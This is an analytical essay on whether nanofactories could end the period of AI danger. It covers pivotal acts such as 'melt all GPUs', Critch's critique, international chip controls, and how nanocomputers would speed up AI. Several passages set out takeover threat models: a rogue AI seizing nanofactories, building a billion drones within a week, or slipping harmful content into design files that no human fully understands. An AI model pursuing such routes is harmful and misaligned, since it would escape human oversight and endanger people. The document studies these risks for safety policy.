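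The main suggestions for ending the period of danger with nanotechnology are that the owner of the nanofactories could find and stop unsafe AI projects, gain a decisive lead over every rival, make people so rich that they have less reason to fight, or scan human brains and run emulations of them as very fast researchers.

### Finding and stopping unsafe AI projects

In an online discussion, one commenter argued that anyone who developed safe nanotechnology before unfriendly AI was built should be able to suppress further work on AGI by spying on dangerous research and sabotaging it.

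Nanofactories could supply the hardware for spying. A trillion one-milligram sensors would weigh a thousand tonnes and provide about 6,700 sensors for every square kilometre of land on Earth. If manufacturing took 10 megajoules per kilogram, factories using one gigawatt of power could make them all in less than three hours.

Interpreting the recordings would be harder. If each sensor sent only a thousand bits per second, the owner would have to process a million gigabits every second. Software would have to pick out the few signals that matter, and recognizing a dangerous AI project from scattered traces may itself require advanced AI.

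Nanoscale sensors would mostly help to find small, secret AI projects, since a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is very hard to hide. Once inspectors find a dangerous project, a government with authority over it can order the power off. Sabotage would be useful if that government refused, but the owner of the nanofactories would then be attacking another country.

The best-known example of stopping AI this way is Yudkowsky's "melt all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that train and run most large AI models. In it, an AI creates nanomachines that find and melt the world's GPU farms and prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. Yudkowsky says this would count as a pivotal act because it would suspend AGI development indefinitely.

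He also says that the example is unrealistic, which is partly why he uses it. He thinks any real pivotal act would sound outrageous, so he prefers an example that he can immediately say nobody should carry out. The nanomachines would have to move through the open air all over the Earth, cope with bacteria, and recognize GPU farms without damaging people or vital infrastructure. He says that aligning an AI to do this safely is much harder than aligning one to carry out the easiest pivotal act he can see.

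Taking the AI out of the example doesn't remove that difficulty. A nanofactory could build the machines, but somebody would still have to design them and write the software that selects their targets. One reader thought that "blind" grey goo, which consumes whatever it touches, was obviously possible, but that building machines that seek out computer chips could be a completely different challenge.

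Other readers doubted that destroying GPUs would be enough. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and engineers could study how the nanomachines identify a GPU and then design a chip they would not detect. One participant replied that the owner of such machines could respond with further moves. That is plausible, but it turns a single act into permanent enforcement. Another reader concluded that any real pivotal act would require the team behind it to become a world government.

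Yudkowsky accepts that there is a political problem even if the technical one is solvable. He doesn't expect the owners of the big AI laboratories, or their governments, to knowingly go along with a pivotal act. The least implausible route he could imagine was an emergency pact between an AI company's leader and a small state such as Singapore. A reader replied that larger governments would be very tempted to seize the technology, and that a small state would face enormous pressure after destroying so much of other people's property.

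### Whether anyone should plan such an act

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that even planning to shut down other projects by force does harm. An AGI company that intends to use its AI against competitors, through hacking, physical sabotage, propaganda or threats, has to hire people who are willing to be hostile towards the rest of the world. In his view, these people will find it hard to work with outsiders, and as the team grows they will begin to distrust each other. If they do get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them. Staff who leave will also tell other companies about the plan, and those companies will race harder and take more risks because they fear an attack.

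Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets unsafe projects continue, one of them probably will. He denies that the first company with safe AGI must therefore destroy its competitors' hardware. He thinks that long before that point, a company will have surprising new capabilities it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

Most of his objection also applies to a nanotechnology project with the same aim. It may even be stronger there, because a nanofactory would probably take ten years or more to develop, giving rivals much longer to find out about the plan and respond.

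But Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country develops AGI unsafely. He objects to AGI companies planning this. A public body that openly developed nanotechnology for emergencies would avoid much of his criticism, provided enough countries accepted its authority.

Several readers thought Critch was too hopeful about outsiders. One wrote that people who favour pivotal acts are mostly just much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another, in the LessWrong comments on *Pivotal Act Intentions*, said that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without trying to show that they were harder than getting all the major governments to act together. Someone, apparently Critch, replied that the intention to carry out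 a pivotal act causes fear and panic in other laboratories for years before anyone acts, and that an analysis of the act alone leaves this out.

Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposes spreading the work over many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but he would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and ran parts of it. He thinks a process would be safer because it could happen gradually and would cause less alarm.

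Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening than melting GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. In the same discussion, another commenter asked what would happen if the system wrongly identified a rogue AI in China or Russia. A third argued that software able to detect rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, which would probably make it hackable. Nanotechnology would make the devices cheaper but would not solve any of these problems.

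The follow-up also quotes Yudkowsky's argument that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that would prevent anyone else from building a destructive AGI, but that an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous. Critch agrees. The argument doesn't seem to rule out a safe nanofactory, because the factory itself would be safe by having no goals rather than by being weak. But the factory only makes things. Whatever then stops AI projects all over the world has to be powerful, and people or software must direct it.

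### A decisive lead

Nanofactories might also let one country or alliance get so far ahead of its rivals that it could insist on a ban on unsafe AI. The nanofactories would supply only the production capacity. The country or alliance would still need designs for what to make, forces to use the products, and a political decision to impose the ban.

The early growth would be impressive. At Snodin's threshold, where a nanofactory makes its own mass every three days, a country that starts a month before its rival is ten doublings ahead, which is about a thousandfold lead in machinery. But if each country has one gigawatt of power for its factories, the lead soon shrinks:

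| Days after the leader starts | Leader's machinery | Rival's machinery | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 26,000 tonnes | 26 tonnes | 1,000 to 1 |
| 365 | 2.5 million tonnes | 2.3 million tonnes | 1.1 to 1 |

After day 74 the power limit holds back the leader, while the rival keeps doubling for another month. So a month's lead is decisive only if the leader acts quickly, or finds much more power than the rival can. Acting quickly would mean confronting a nuclear-armed rival with weapons that nobody had used before, a few weeks after making them.

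A lead of several years would be much more useful because the leader could also build power stations and test its products. But a lead that long is hard to keep, because other governments would see what was possible and could copy or steal the technology, or attack before the leader was ready.

AI could give a country the same kind of lead without nanofactories. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe an "industrial explosion" with three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and atomically precise manufacturing comes last. They also discuss whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. The gap in growth rates wouldn't have to be enormous. If one economy grows by 150% a year and another that starts at the same size grows by 100%, the first is about nine times as large after ten years.

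A decisive lead also makes the country that holds it a source of danger. A country that can impose a ban on AI can impose other things too, and its own leaders may decide that the ban shouldn't apply to them, which a nanofactory can't prevent.

### Abundance and reasons for conflict

A gentler possibility is that nanofactories make people so rich that they have less reason to fight or race. Drexler makes the general argument in a 2018 talk and in an essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). "Paretotopian" comes from "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The essay is about abundance from AI, but its reasoning doesn't depend on which technology provides the abundance.

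Drexler considers two actors, $A$ and $B$, who divide a fixed quantity of resources:

$$Q_A + Q_B = 1$$

If total resources are fixed, anything $A$ gains, $B$ loses. He then assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same amount. Suppose $A$ and $B$ start with equal shares and the total becomes a thousand times larger. An equal split gives each of them about ten doublings, and taking 90% of the new total would give $A$ less than one more.

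Drexler adds that trying to take so much invites conflict, in which both sides could lose a great deal. He doesn't quantify this risk, but his model makes it easy to. Suppose that a failed grab leaves $A$ with only its original resources. The last column shows how high the risk of failure must be before $A$ would do better to accept an equal split.

| Total resources | Gain from an equal split | Gain from taking 90% | Risk that makes the grab not worth it |
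|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 doublings | 0.85 doublings | 100% |
| 50% larger | 0.58 doublings | 1.43 doublings | 59% |
| 1,000 times larger | 9.97 doublings | 10.81 doublings | 8% |

This argument is strong if the model is right, because with a thousandfold expansion, even a fairly small risk of war outweighs the gains from greed.

Without that risk, the logarithmic model supports Drexler's argument less well. Taking 90% instead of 50% is worth 0.85 doublings in every row, so the temptation to be greedy hasn't shrunk. He acknowledges this in a footnote and replies that real people don't value every doubling equally. Someone with $100,000 a year would care a lot about getting $200,000, but much less about whether a windfall brought them $100 million or $200 million a year. This reply depends on people seeing the whole expansion as one decision. If it arrives in small steps, each step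 could restart the argument about shares.

Nanofactories might not deliver a thousandfold expansion. The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3,500 gigawatts. Generating a thousand times as much with solar panels that average 40 watts per square metre would require covering nearly 90 million square kilometres, more than half of the world's land. More efficient products could reduce the energy needed, and factories could eventually work in space, but some things, such as land, could stay expensive even if manufacturing became very cheap.

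The argument is weakest on power and security, which are the main motives for an AI race between governments. Governments want AI partly because they fear what a rival would do with it. Drexler says that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He also says that countries with very unequal resources could still defend themselves, but defers his explanation. He notes that religion, ethnicity and old grievances can also keep a conflict going after its original economic cause has disappeared.

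Abundance also does nothing to stop a company from building unsafe AI by mistake. Its staff may have no wish to fight anyone and may sincerely believe their system is safe. Cheap goods could make it easier for governments to agree on limits, since they would lose less by waiting for the benefits of AI, but it would still take those limits to prevent such a mistake.

### Scanned brains and faster researchers

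Nanotechnology might also help people solve the AI problem instead of postponing it. If nanoscale instruments made whole brain emulation possible, their owner could make many copies of the best researchers and run them at high speed. A thousand emulated researchers working a thousand times faster than a human would do a million researcher-years of work in one calendar year. They could look for a way to make AI safe, or monitor AI projects.

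In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one participant prefers emulating the best thinkers to melting GPUs. Thousands of very fast emulations might be able to follow AGI development around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without mass destruction of property. But the participant assumes that an AGI builds the emulations, so the nanotechnology proposal would need another way to get them.

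A nanofactory could supply the probes and scanners to map a brain and the computers to run an emulation of it, but not the neuroscience. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how each neuron behaves, and nobody knows exactly which details an emulation needs.

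Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that this route would probably lead to AI first. Scanning a brain neuron by neuron would most likely require sophisticated molecular nanotechnology, although he mentioned a suggestion that improving existing microscopes might be enough. The same nanotechnology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains combined. Researchers would also have several years of very detailed recordings of working neural circuits before they could scan a whole brain accurately. They would therefore have far more computing power than AI requires, and probably much better cognitive science.

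Yudkowsky thought that upgrading the scanned brain would be harder still. The brain didn't evolve to be modified, and a small change in its chemistry can cause serious mental illness. To make it much smarter without driving it insane, someone would have to understand its high-level functions very well. He compared this to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and thought it would be easier to build the aeroplane first.

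The argument about upgrading doesn't rule out plain copies. A fast emulation of an ordinary, sane researcher could be very useful even if it were no more intelligent than the original. One forum participant suggested that a nanotechnology system might learn to copy small pieces of living tissue accurately, then whole animals of increasing complexity, and finally people. The copies would run inefficiently, but making them wouldn't require a full theory of the brain. Another participant suspected that the main obstacle would be neuroscience, not computing power.

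Yudkowsky's argument about computers is harder to answer. As of late 2026, AI companies have come close to general AI without nanocomputers or detailed brain scans, so his prediction about which would come first looks right, though AI took another route. If governments halted AI to leave time for emulation, the emulation project would steadily increase the computing power available to anyone who broke the halt. It would also abandon the goal of avoiding general AI, since a running copy of a human mind could do any intellectual task a person can.

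Enhancing living researchers would avoid copying minds, but it would probably be slow. Yudkowsky expected difficulties with safety and regulators, and pointed out that even geniuses take years to learn their field. A treatment also has to produce people who are better than the best researchers now available, since turning an average person into a very clever one doesn't help much when very clever people already exist. A nanofactory could make the medical devices, but it couldn't shorten a ten-year safety trial.

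### Production, research and decisions

A nanofactory provides only the production for each of these plans. Someone still has to design the products, write the software that controls them, interpret what they find, and decide when to act. General AI could do all of this and also run the factories.

The difference matters most when time is short. In the same 2008 work, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that solves protein folding, orders custom proteins from ordinary laboratories, and has the beginnings of nanotechnology about a week later. That timetable is speculative, and there are good reasons to think the laboratory work would take much longer. Even so, a general AI could at least try to develop nanotechnology, but a nanofactory can't invent a way to make AI safe.

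Narrow AI could fill some of the gaps, for example by designing parts or sorting sensor data, and political authority could make up for others. One commenter on Critch's first post described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. A group with unlimited ability of either kind could change the world without having any of the other. Realistic plans need some of both, and a group with less of one needs more of the other. A nanofactory adds a lot of one kind of technical ability, so its owner would still need much more political ability than the owner of a well-aligned superintelligence.

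This limitation can also be an advantage, because a tool without goals leaves decisions to people. A nanofactory won't deceive its operators or resist being switched off. If they ask for the wrong thing, they can stop the machine and change the design file, at least while the products are still inside it. An AI with much more leverage could do much more damage if its goals were wrong.

Drexler thinks AI itself can have some of this advantage. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he describes a superintelligent translation system that knows a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives. He doesn't regard it as an agent, because it only turns text into other text. For larger decisions, he expects AI systems to present options and leave the choice to senior people, who won't want to give up their power. If he is right, a nanofactory should be compared with AI tools that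 also do research. Those tools would have more leverage than a nanofactory, without necessarily having goals of their own.

The remaining danger is the people in charge. In the same talk, Drexler says he worries less about whether organizations can make aligned AI than about whether the organizations "are aligned with general goals". The same worry applies to whoever owns a nanofactory. With either technology, whether those in control are aligned with general goals depends on laws and institutions rather than engineering.

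### An agreed limit on AI chips

If so much depends on institutions anyway, they might be able to gain the time without nanotechnology. The most detailed recent proposal is Plan A, published in July 2026 in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario of what the group thinks should happen, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor, explains how the agreement works. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them. They use customer records to trace existing chips, expecting to find about 98.5%, and move them into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. Both countries raise the permitted level of AI at the same pace, and stop in the mid-2030s at systems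 about as capable as the best human experts. They use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

This would do the job of the nanoscale spies and saboteurs with mostly ordinary equipment. The monitoring devices would take one or two years to develop. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. That may be more than a nanofactory programme would cost, but the monitoring would be ready much sooner. Each side could also fit its new data centres with switches that let its rivals disable them if the agreement collapsed, or build them in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

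Nanoscale sensors could help find the missing 1.5% of chips. But the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using only those chips would need more than ten years to become decisive, so finding them isn't urgent.

*Introducing Plan A* expects the agreement to last only a decade or two, partly because arms control treaties tend to collapse, and partly because better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment that a university could afford. Inspectors would then have to watch far more than a few thousand buildings, which would make cheap, widespread sensors more valuable. A nanotechnology programme started alongside the agreement might just be ready by then.

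Under Plan A, though, AI at the level of top human experts would arrive well before that and could speed up the development of nanotechnology. The scenario includes enormous nano-assembly plants in special economic zones that all parties monitor. Nanotechnology without general AI would fit better with a stricter agreement, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That proposal would limit the size of AI training runs, track chips, and ban research that advances towards superintelligence, until AI development can continue safely.

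Nanofactories could also make either agreement unenforceable. Inspectors can watch a handful of chip factories, but couldn't easily watch every desktop machine able to make computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that even a rough doubling in the production of consumer electronics might force the parties to cap sales, or to redesign the chips so that nobody could use them to train AI. Nanofactories that make processors would be a much bigger problem, so the agreement would have to control nanofactories at least as strictly as AI chips.

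Plan A has many critics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes the claim that it would work without trust, since each country would have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware, and the other country not to use inspections for spying. He also says that many of the verification systems don't exist yet. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, and that AI regulation would disadvantage the United States more than China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want talks between the two countries to remain a modest exchange of technical practices rather than become arms control negotiations.

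These objections are serious, but nearly all of them apply to the nanotechnology proposal too. It also needs governments to restrain AI until the nanofactories are ready. Governments that can do this already have most of what the nanotechnology was supposed to provide, and if they can't, the nanofactories will come too late.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. That gives a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and the world avoids catastrophe. By comparison, the 10% estimate for a billion-dollar nanotechnology programme, which assumes a halt certain to last until 2040, is only the chance of getting a nanofactory. Its owner would still need one of the four plans to work.

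## How nanotechnology would speed up AI

A nanofactory finished during a halt on general AI would make the halt harder to maintain, because its precise manufacturing would make computers cheaper and more efficient. Cheaper computing would let more people train and run large AI models. General AI would then arrive sooner, without anyone having learned more about how to make it safe.

How much sooner AI would arrive depends on how good the computers built with nanotechnology would be. Drexler's published figures are a starting point, though nobody has built one of these computers.

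### Computing with moving parts

Drexler's best-known design, rod logic, uses sliding rods with knobs instead of transistors. A knob on one rod either blocks another rod or lets it pass, much as a transistor blocks or passes a current. Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* explains that arrays of these rods could form much of the control circuitry of a processor running at about a billion cycles per second.

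The performance list from *Nanosystems* that Open Philanthropy reproduces gives 10^16 instructions per second per watt. Each logic gate would switch in about a tenth of a nanosecond and lose less than 10^-21 joules as heat. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the gates can lose this little only if they don't erase information when they switch. Engineers call this reversible logic because the inputs can be recovered from the outputs.

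A later design needs only stiff links and rotating joints. In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018) calculate that at 100 million cycles per second, friction in each joint would waste about 2.4 × 10^-27 joules. A basic component with several joints would waste about ten times as much, still far below the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. But the component they modelled has 120,695 atoms, compared with 18 carbon atoms in CBN's X-shaped structure.

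In an online discussion of *Nanosystems*, one critic argued that random motion would cause too many errors in rods as small and fast as Drexler's. The critic accepted that larger, slower rods would eventually work, but doubted that they could compete with transistors. If the critic is right, nanofactories might do more for AI by making better electronic chips than by making mechanical ones.

### About a thousandfold

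NVIDIA gives specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, the company's leading model in 2026. Together they perform 7 × 10^20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. The gain from Drexler's computers would be

$$\frac{10^{16}}{7 \times 10^{20} / 10^{8}} = \frac{10^{16}}{7 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1{,}400$$

The ratio is about 700 for 4-bit numbers and 6,250 for 16-bit numbers. It also falls somewhat if we count the chip's power but not the rest of the data centre's. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) puts the chip's maximum power at 1,800 or 2,300 watts, depending on its settings, which gives a ratio of roughly 1,000 to 1,300 at 8 bits.

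These ratios compare instructions with operations, which are different units. An instruction is one step of a general-purpose program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. The operations in NVIDIA's figures are single multiplications or additions. If Drexler's processor needed ten instructions for each useful operation, the gain would be only about 140-fold.

But anyone who had Drexler's gates and wanted to train AI would arrange them as an AI chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a highly optimized chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. At 10^-21 joules per switch, even 3,000 switches would use about 24,000 times less energy than Rubin uses per operation. This excludes the energy needed to move data, which is a large part of the total in present chips. A thousandfold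 gain is therefore a reasonable round estimate, but the true gain could be ten times smaller or more than ten times larger.

A thousandfold gain is ten doublings. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. At that rate, ten doublings take seven and a half years. But much of that growth comes from selling more chips. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency alone would take about 27 years.

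Ordinary silicon might not reach Drexler's figure. Ho and colleagues estimate its limit at about 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, some 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip when they wrote. This estimate is very uncertain and could easily be five times too high or too low. Drexler's figure is only about twice as large, although one of his instructions would usually do more work than a 4-bit operation. Nanotechnology could exceed the silicon limit because the estimate excludes reversible logic and engineered nanomaterials.

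### Why cheap manufacturing matters more than efficiency

Better energy efficiency alone would hardly make AI cheaper. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run it for five years would cost about $3,000. The table shows the total cost if nanotechnology makes the chip, the electricity, or both a thousand times cheaper for the same amount of computing.

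| What becomes 1,000 times cheaper | Chip | Electricity | Total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30,000 | $3,000 | $33,000 | none |
| Electricity | $30,000 | $3 | $30,003 | 1.1-fold |
| Chip | $30 | $3,000 | $3,030 | 11-fold |
| Both | $30 | $3 | $33 | 1,000-fold |

A nanofactory could plausibly do both. Drexler's list includes removing 100,000 watts of heat from a cubic centimetre. A computer of that size and power would carry out 10^21 instructions per second, slightly more than the number of 8-bit operations in NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre. If it were solid diamond, it would weigh 3.5 grams and cost $3.50 at Snodin's threshold of $1000 per kilogram, not counting the cooling and power equipment.

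As of mid-2026, the largest AI training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If each instruction did the work of one operation, the one-centimetre computer could repeat it in six days, using about $1,400 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data centre would use about $2 million of electricity for the same run. These figures assume that everything on Drexler's list works and that the machine never waits for data, so they are closer to an upper bound on performance than a forecast. But even if the computer were a hundred times worse, a small company could afford a training run that only the largest AI developers can afford now.

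### Who counts this against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that more computing power lets developers build AI with less understanding of intelligence, but doesn't help them make it friendly. He therefore counted any technology that increases computing power as a net harm. For the same reason, he wanted friendly AI to come before nanotechnology.

He probably went too far in saying that computing power does nothing for safety. Safety researchers also train models and run experiments, and cheap computing would let them do more. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of a book by Nick Bostrom, points out that better hardware also helped indirectly, since it led to personal computers and the internet, which helped a community concerned about AI risk to form. But developers already have reliable methods for using extra computing power to make a model more capable, and nobody has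 an equally reliable method for using it to make a model safer.

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), Bostrom listed faster development of strong AI as one of three existential risks from nanotechnology, but found arms races and grey goo more troubling. He thought faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk overall.

Snodin very tentatively guesses that nanotechnology would bring transformative AI forward, through better computers, before it had much effect on weapons, good or bad. This timing would be bad for the proposal, because the owner of the first nanofactories would still be working out how to use them for protection when others were already training AI on better chips.

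### Nanotechnology in the hands of AI

Nanofactories could make AI more dangerous in ways besides providing better computers. One writer who was once eager to help develop nanotechnology tried a design program that Drexler had launched, but was then unsure whether to contribute, at least half because of concern about AI. If powerful nanotechnology already exists when AI becomes more capable than people, AI could take control of the world somewhat more easily. The writer sees only a small chance that this would be decisive, and thinks it more likely that nanotechnology would help a country or company with a lead in AI conquer everyone else.

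An AI may think much faster than people, but it can only act at their pace if it has to act through them. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that such an AI would look for a fast way to affect the physical world, and that molecular nanotechnology would suit it well because the machines work quickly and can copy themselves. The AI would first have to develop nanofactories, probably with the help of human laboratories, unless people had already built some, in which case it would only need to gain control of them.

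In replies to readers, the same writer imagined a rogue AI making a billion drones of a new design in about a week. If each drone weighed 10 grams and took 10 megajoules per kilogram to make, this would need about 165 megawatts, much less than a large power station supplies. The work would take about 170 tonnes of nanofactories at Drexler's production rate, or 4,300 tonnes at Snodin's threshold. A country that had used nanofactories for a few months could easily have that many.

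One reader objected that building nanotechnology now would help people far more than it would help a superintelligence, which could develop it without our help. People could use the extra industrial capacity to protect themselves, for example by putting cheap pathogen detectors everywhere. Another reader replied that an AI without good robots needs people to run the power stations, so it has a reason to keep people alive. Even a limited nanofactory could remove that dependence, because expanding one is much easier than building one from nothing.

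A prediction market that the writer cites put the first Drexler-style assembler about a year after superintelligence. If that is right, nanofactories that already existed would save a hostile AI only about a year, but people might need that year to notice what was happening and respond. The AI could use the factories immediately, so defences would help only if people had already designed and installed them.

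Keeping nanofactories off computer networks would make them harder for an AI to seize. But if an AI wrote a product's data file and no human engineer understood all of it, the AI could still put something harmful in the product without controlling the factory.

### When the computing argument fails

On the late-2026 forecasts, general AI will probably arrive on ordinary chips before nanocomputers exist, in which case nanocomputers can't bring it forward. They could still make it cheaper and let people run many more copies. But the nanotechnology proposal makes most sense when governments have halted general AI, and that is also when the argument that nanotechnology would speed up AI is strongest. Such a halt relies on keeping large amounts of computing power away from people who want to build general AI, and nanofactories would make that power cheap.

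The argument also assumes that computing power is what limits AI. Computing power clearly matters, since Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that gives a thousandfold increase in a little over four years. But the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. That is much faster than chips have improved, so better methods must account for much of the fall. If a halt restricted research as well as chips, cheap computers would therefore speed up AI less.

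Nanofactories would have to make good memory as well as processors. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, memory and the packaging that joins a chip's parts, rather than processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. Nothing suggests that memory would be harder for nanofactories to make than processors.

The owner of the technology might refuse to make computers for AI, or sell only nanofactories that reject such designs. This could work as long as one careful owner had all the factories. Control over computing is already fairly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Yet some chips still get past controls. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded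 only $0.6 billion of exports.

Unlike a smuggled chip, a smuggled nanofactory could make more nanofactories. Computers built with nanotechnology would also be much harder to find than a data centre, since a 100-kilowatt computer would draw about as much electricity as a fast charger for electric cars.

### Whether there is a safe place to stop

A cautious government might try to develop nanotechnology only far enough that it provided some protection, and stop before it improved AI. This would be difficult because nanotechnology could improve chips long before anyone had a complete nanofactory.

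Carbon nanotubes are one example. Scientific American's *Carbon Nanotube Computer Hints at Future Beyond Silicon Semiconductors* describes an early computer at Stanford University whose designers had to work around nanotubes that grew in the wrong direction. Their process aligned 99.5% of the nanotubes, but in a chip with a billion nanotubes, the other 0.5% would leave five million misaligned. A machine that always put nanotubes in the right place would help prevent these errors.

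Better wiring and memory could also help, even without a new kind of logic. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, fetching a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. Partial nanotechnology that put memory much closer to the processor could save a lot of energy.

A laboratory instrument with one tip would build chips far too slowly to affect AI progress. A Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors. If each transistor needed just one atomically precise step, a tip that took a minute per step would need about 640,000 years to finish a chip. A machine with a million tips, each taking one step per second, would finish it in about four days. Several hundred such machines could supply a 40,000-chip data centre in a year, even if they couldn't copy themselves or make anything else.

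Chipmakers would also have a reason to pay for this, since they already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research into making finer features. Most other early products of nanotechnology have no obvious buyers, so a hard-path project that needed money would probably work on chips first.

The soft path might do little to speed up AI, because proteins and DNA devices that work in water would make poor processors. But a molecular printer that worked in solution would also do little to end the period of danger, since it couldn't produce sensors or defensive equipment in large quantities. Engineers would need stiff, dry parts and fast parallel production to do that, and they would need the same things to make better chips.

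## Dangers of nanotechnology compared with dangers of AI

Nanofactories that could make better chips could also make weapons, cheaply and in large numbers. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology call war and dictatorship the greatest near-term threats from the technology. They add that trying to prevent one may lead to the other.

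General AI might lead to the same weapons, either by inventing nanofactories or by designing other arms. Comparing the two routes therefore requires knowing which dangers each one adds and how easily people could notice and correct them.

### Cheap weapons

Open Philanthropy gives three reasons why nanofactories would make weapons easier to develop and produce: they could use abundant materials to make everything modern industry makes, they could make more nanofactories, and designers could build and test each new version on the spot. Open Philanthropy was most worried about products such as centrifuges for enriching uranium and new types of drones. A nanofactory can't create uranium, though, so anyone who wanted a nuclear weapon would still need a supply of it.

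Phoenix and Treder expect designers to try riskier ideas, because prototypes could be tested quickly and would cost no more per copy than the finished product. But they think software would take most of the effort in developing "smart" weapons, because controlling a motor in a real robot is much harder than adding one to a design. AI that writes good software would remove much of this obstacle, so the two technologies are more dangerous together than apart.

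Energy would also limit production. Phoenix calculated that a primitive nanofactory might need about 200 kilowatt-hours (720 megajoules) per kilogram of product. At that rate, factories using one gigawatt of power could make 120 tonnes a day, which is still enough for many small weapons. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, they could make 8,600 tonnes a day.

### Arms races and first strikes

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that a full-scale war could destroy them both. Phoenix and Treder doubt that nanofactories would produce a similar standoff. Many countries could join an arms race. They could hide their preparations, because a starter factory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum and could quickly make larger ones. The balance of power could also shift so fast that nobody would trust it.

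They also expect nanotechnology to weaken some ordinary reasons for peace. A country that can make nearly everything it needs from local materials depends less on trade with its neighbours. If it could also rebuild quickly and send robots instead of soldiers, it would lose less in a war.

A country with a short lead might then attack before its rivals caught up. Phoenix and Treder describe how this could become self-reinforcing. If everyone expects the first country with nanofactories to strike at once, a country that develops them and has not been attacked can conclude that it is first. It also knows its lead won't last, so it has a reason to strike immediately. This reasoning fails if a rival might already have nanofactories but be holding back, either because it fears nuclear retaliation or because it has not finished designing its weapons.

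Phoenix told GiveWell he thinks attacking with nanofactory-built weapons would be much easier than defending against them, because an attacker could choose from so many types and sizes. If he is right, a country could not make itself safe by building defences. It might instead try to destroy a rival's technological base or impose very intrusive surveillance on it.

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, are less worried. They point out that of about 200 countries, only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. This precedent is fairly weak, because nuclear weapons are slow and expensive to develop, while nanofactories would be neither once somebody had the first one. Chemical and biological weapons are a better precedent because they are easier to make, and Umbrello and Baum note that they have not led to comparable races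 either. Even so, the Soviet Union kept a sophisticated biological weapons programme long after a 1972 treaty banned such weapons.

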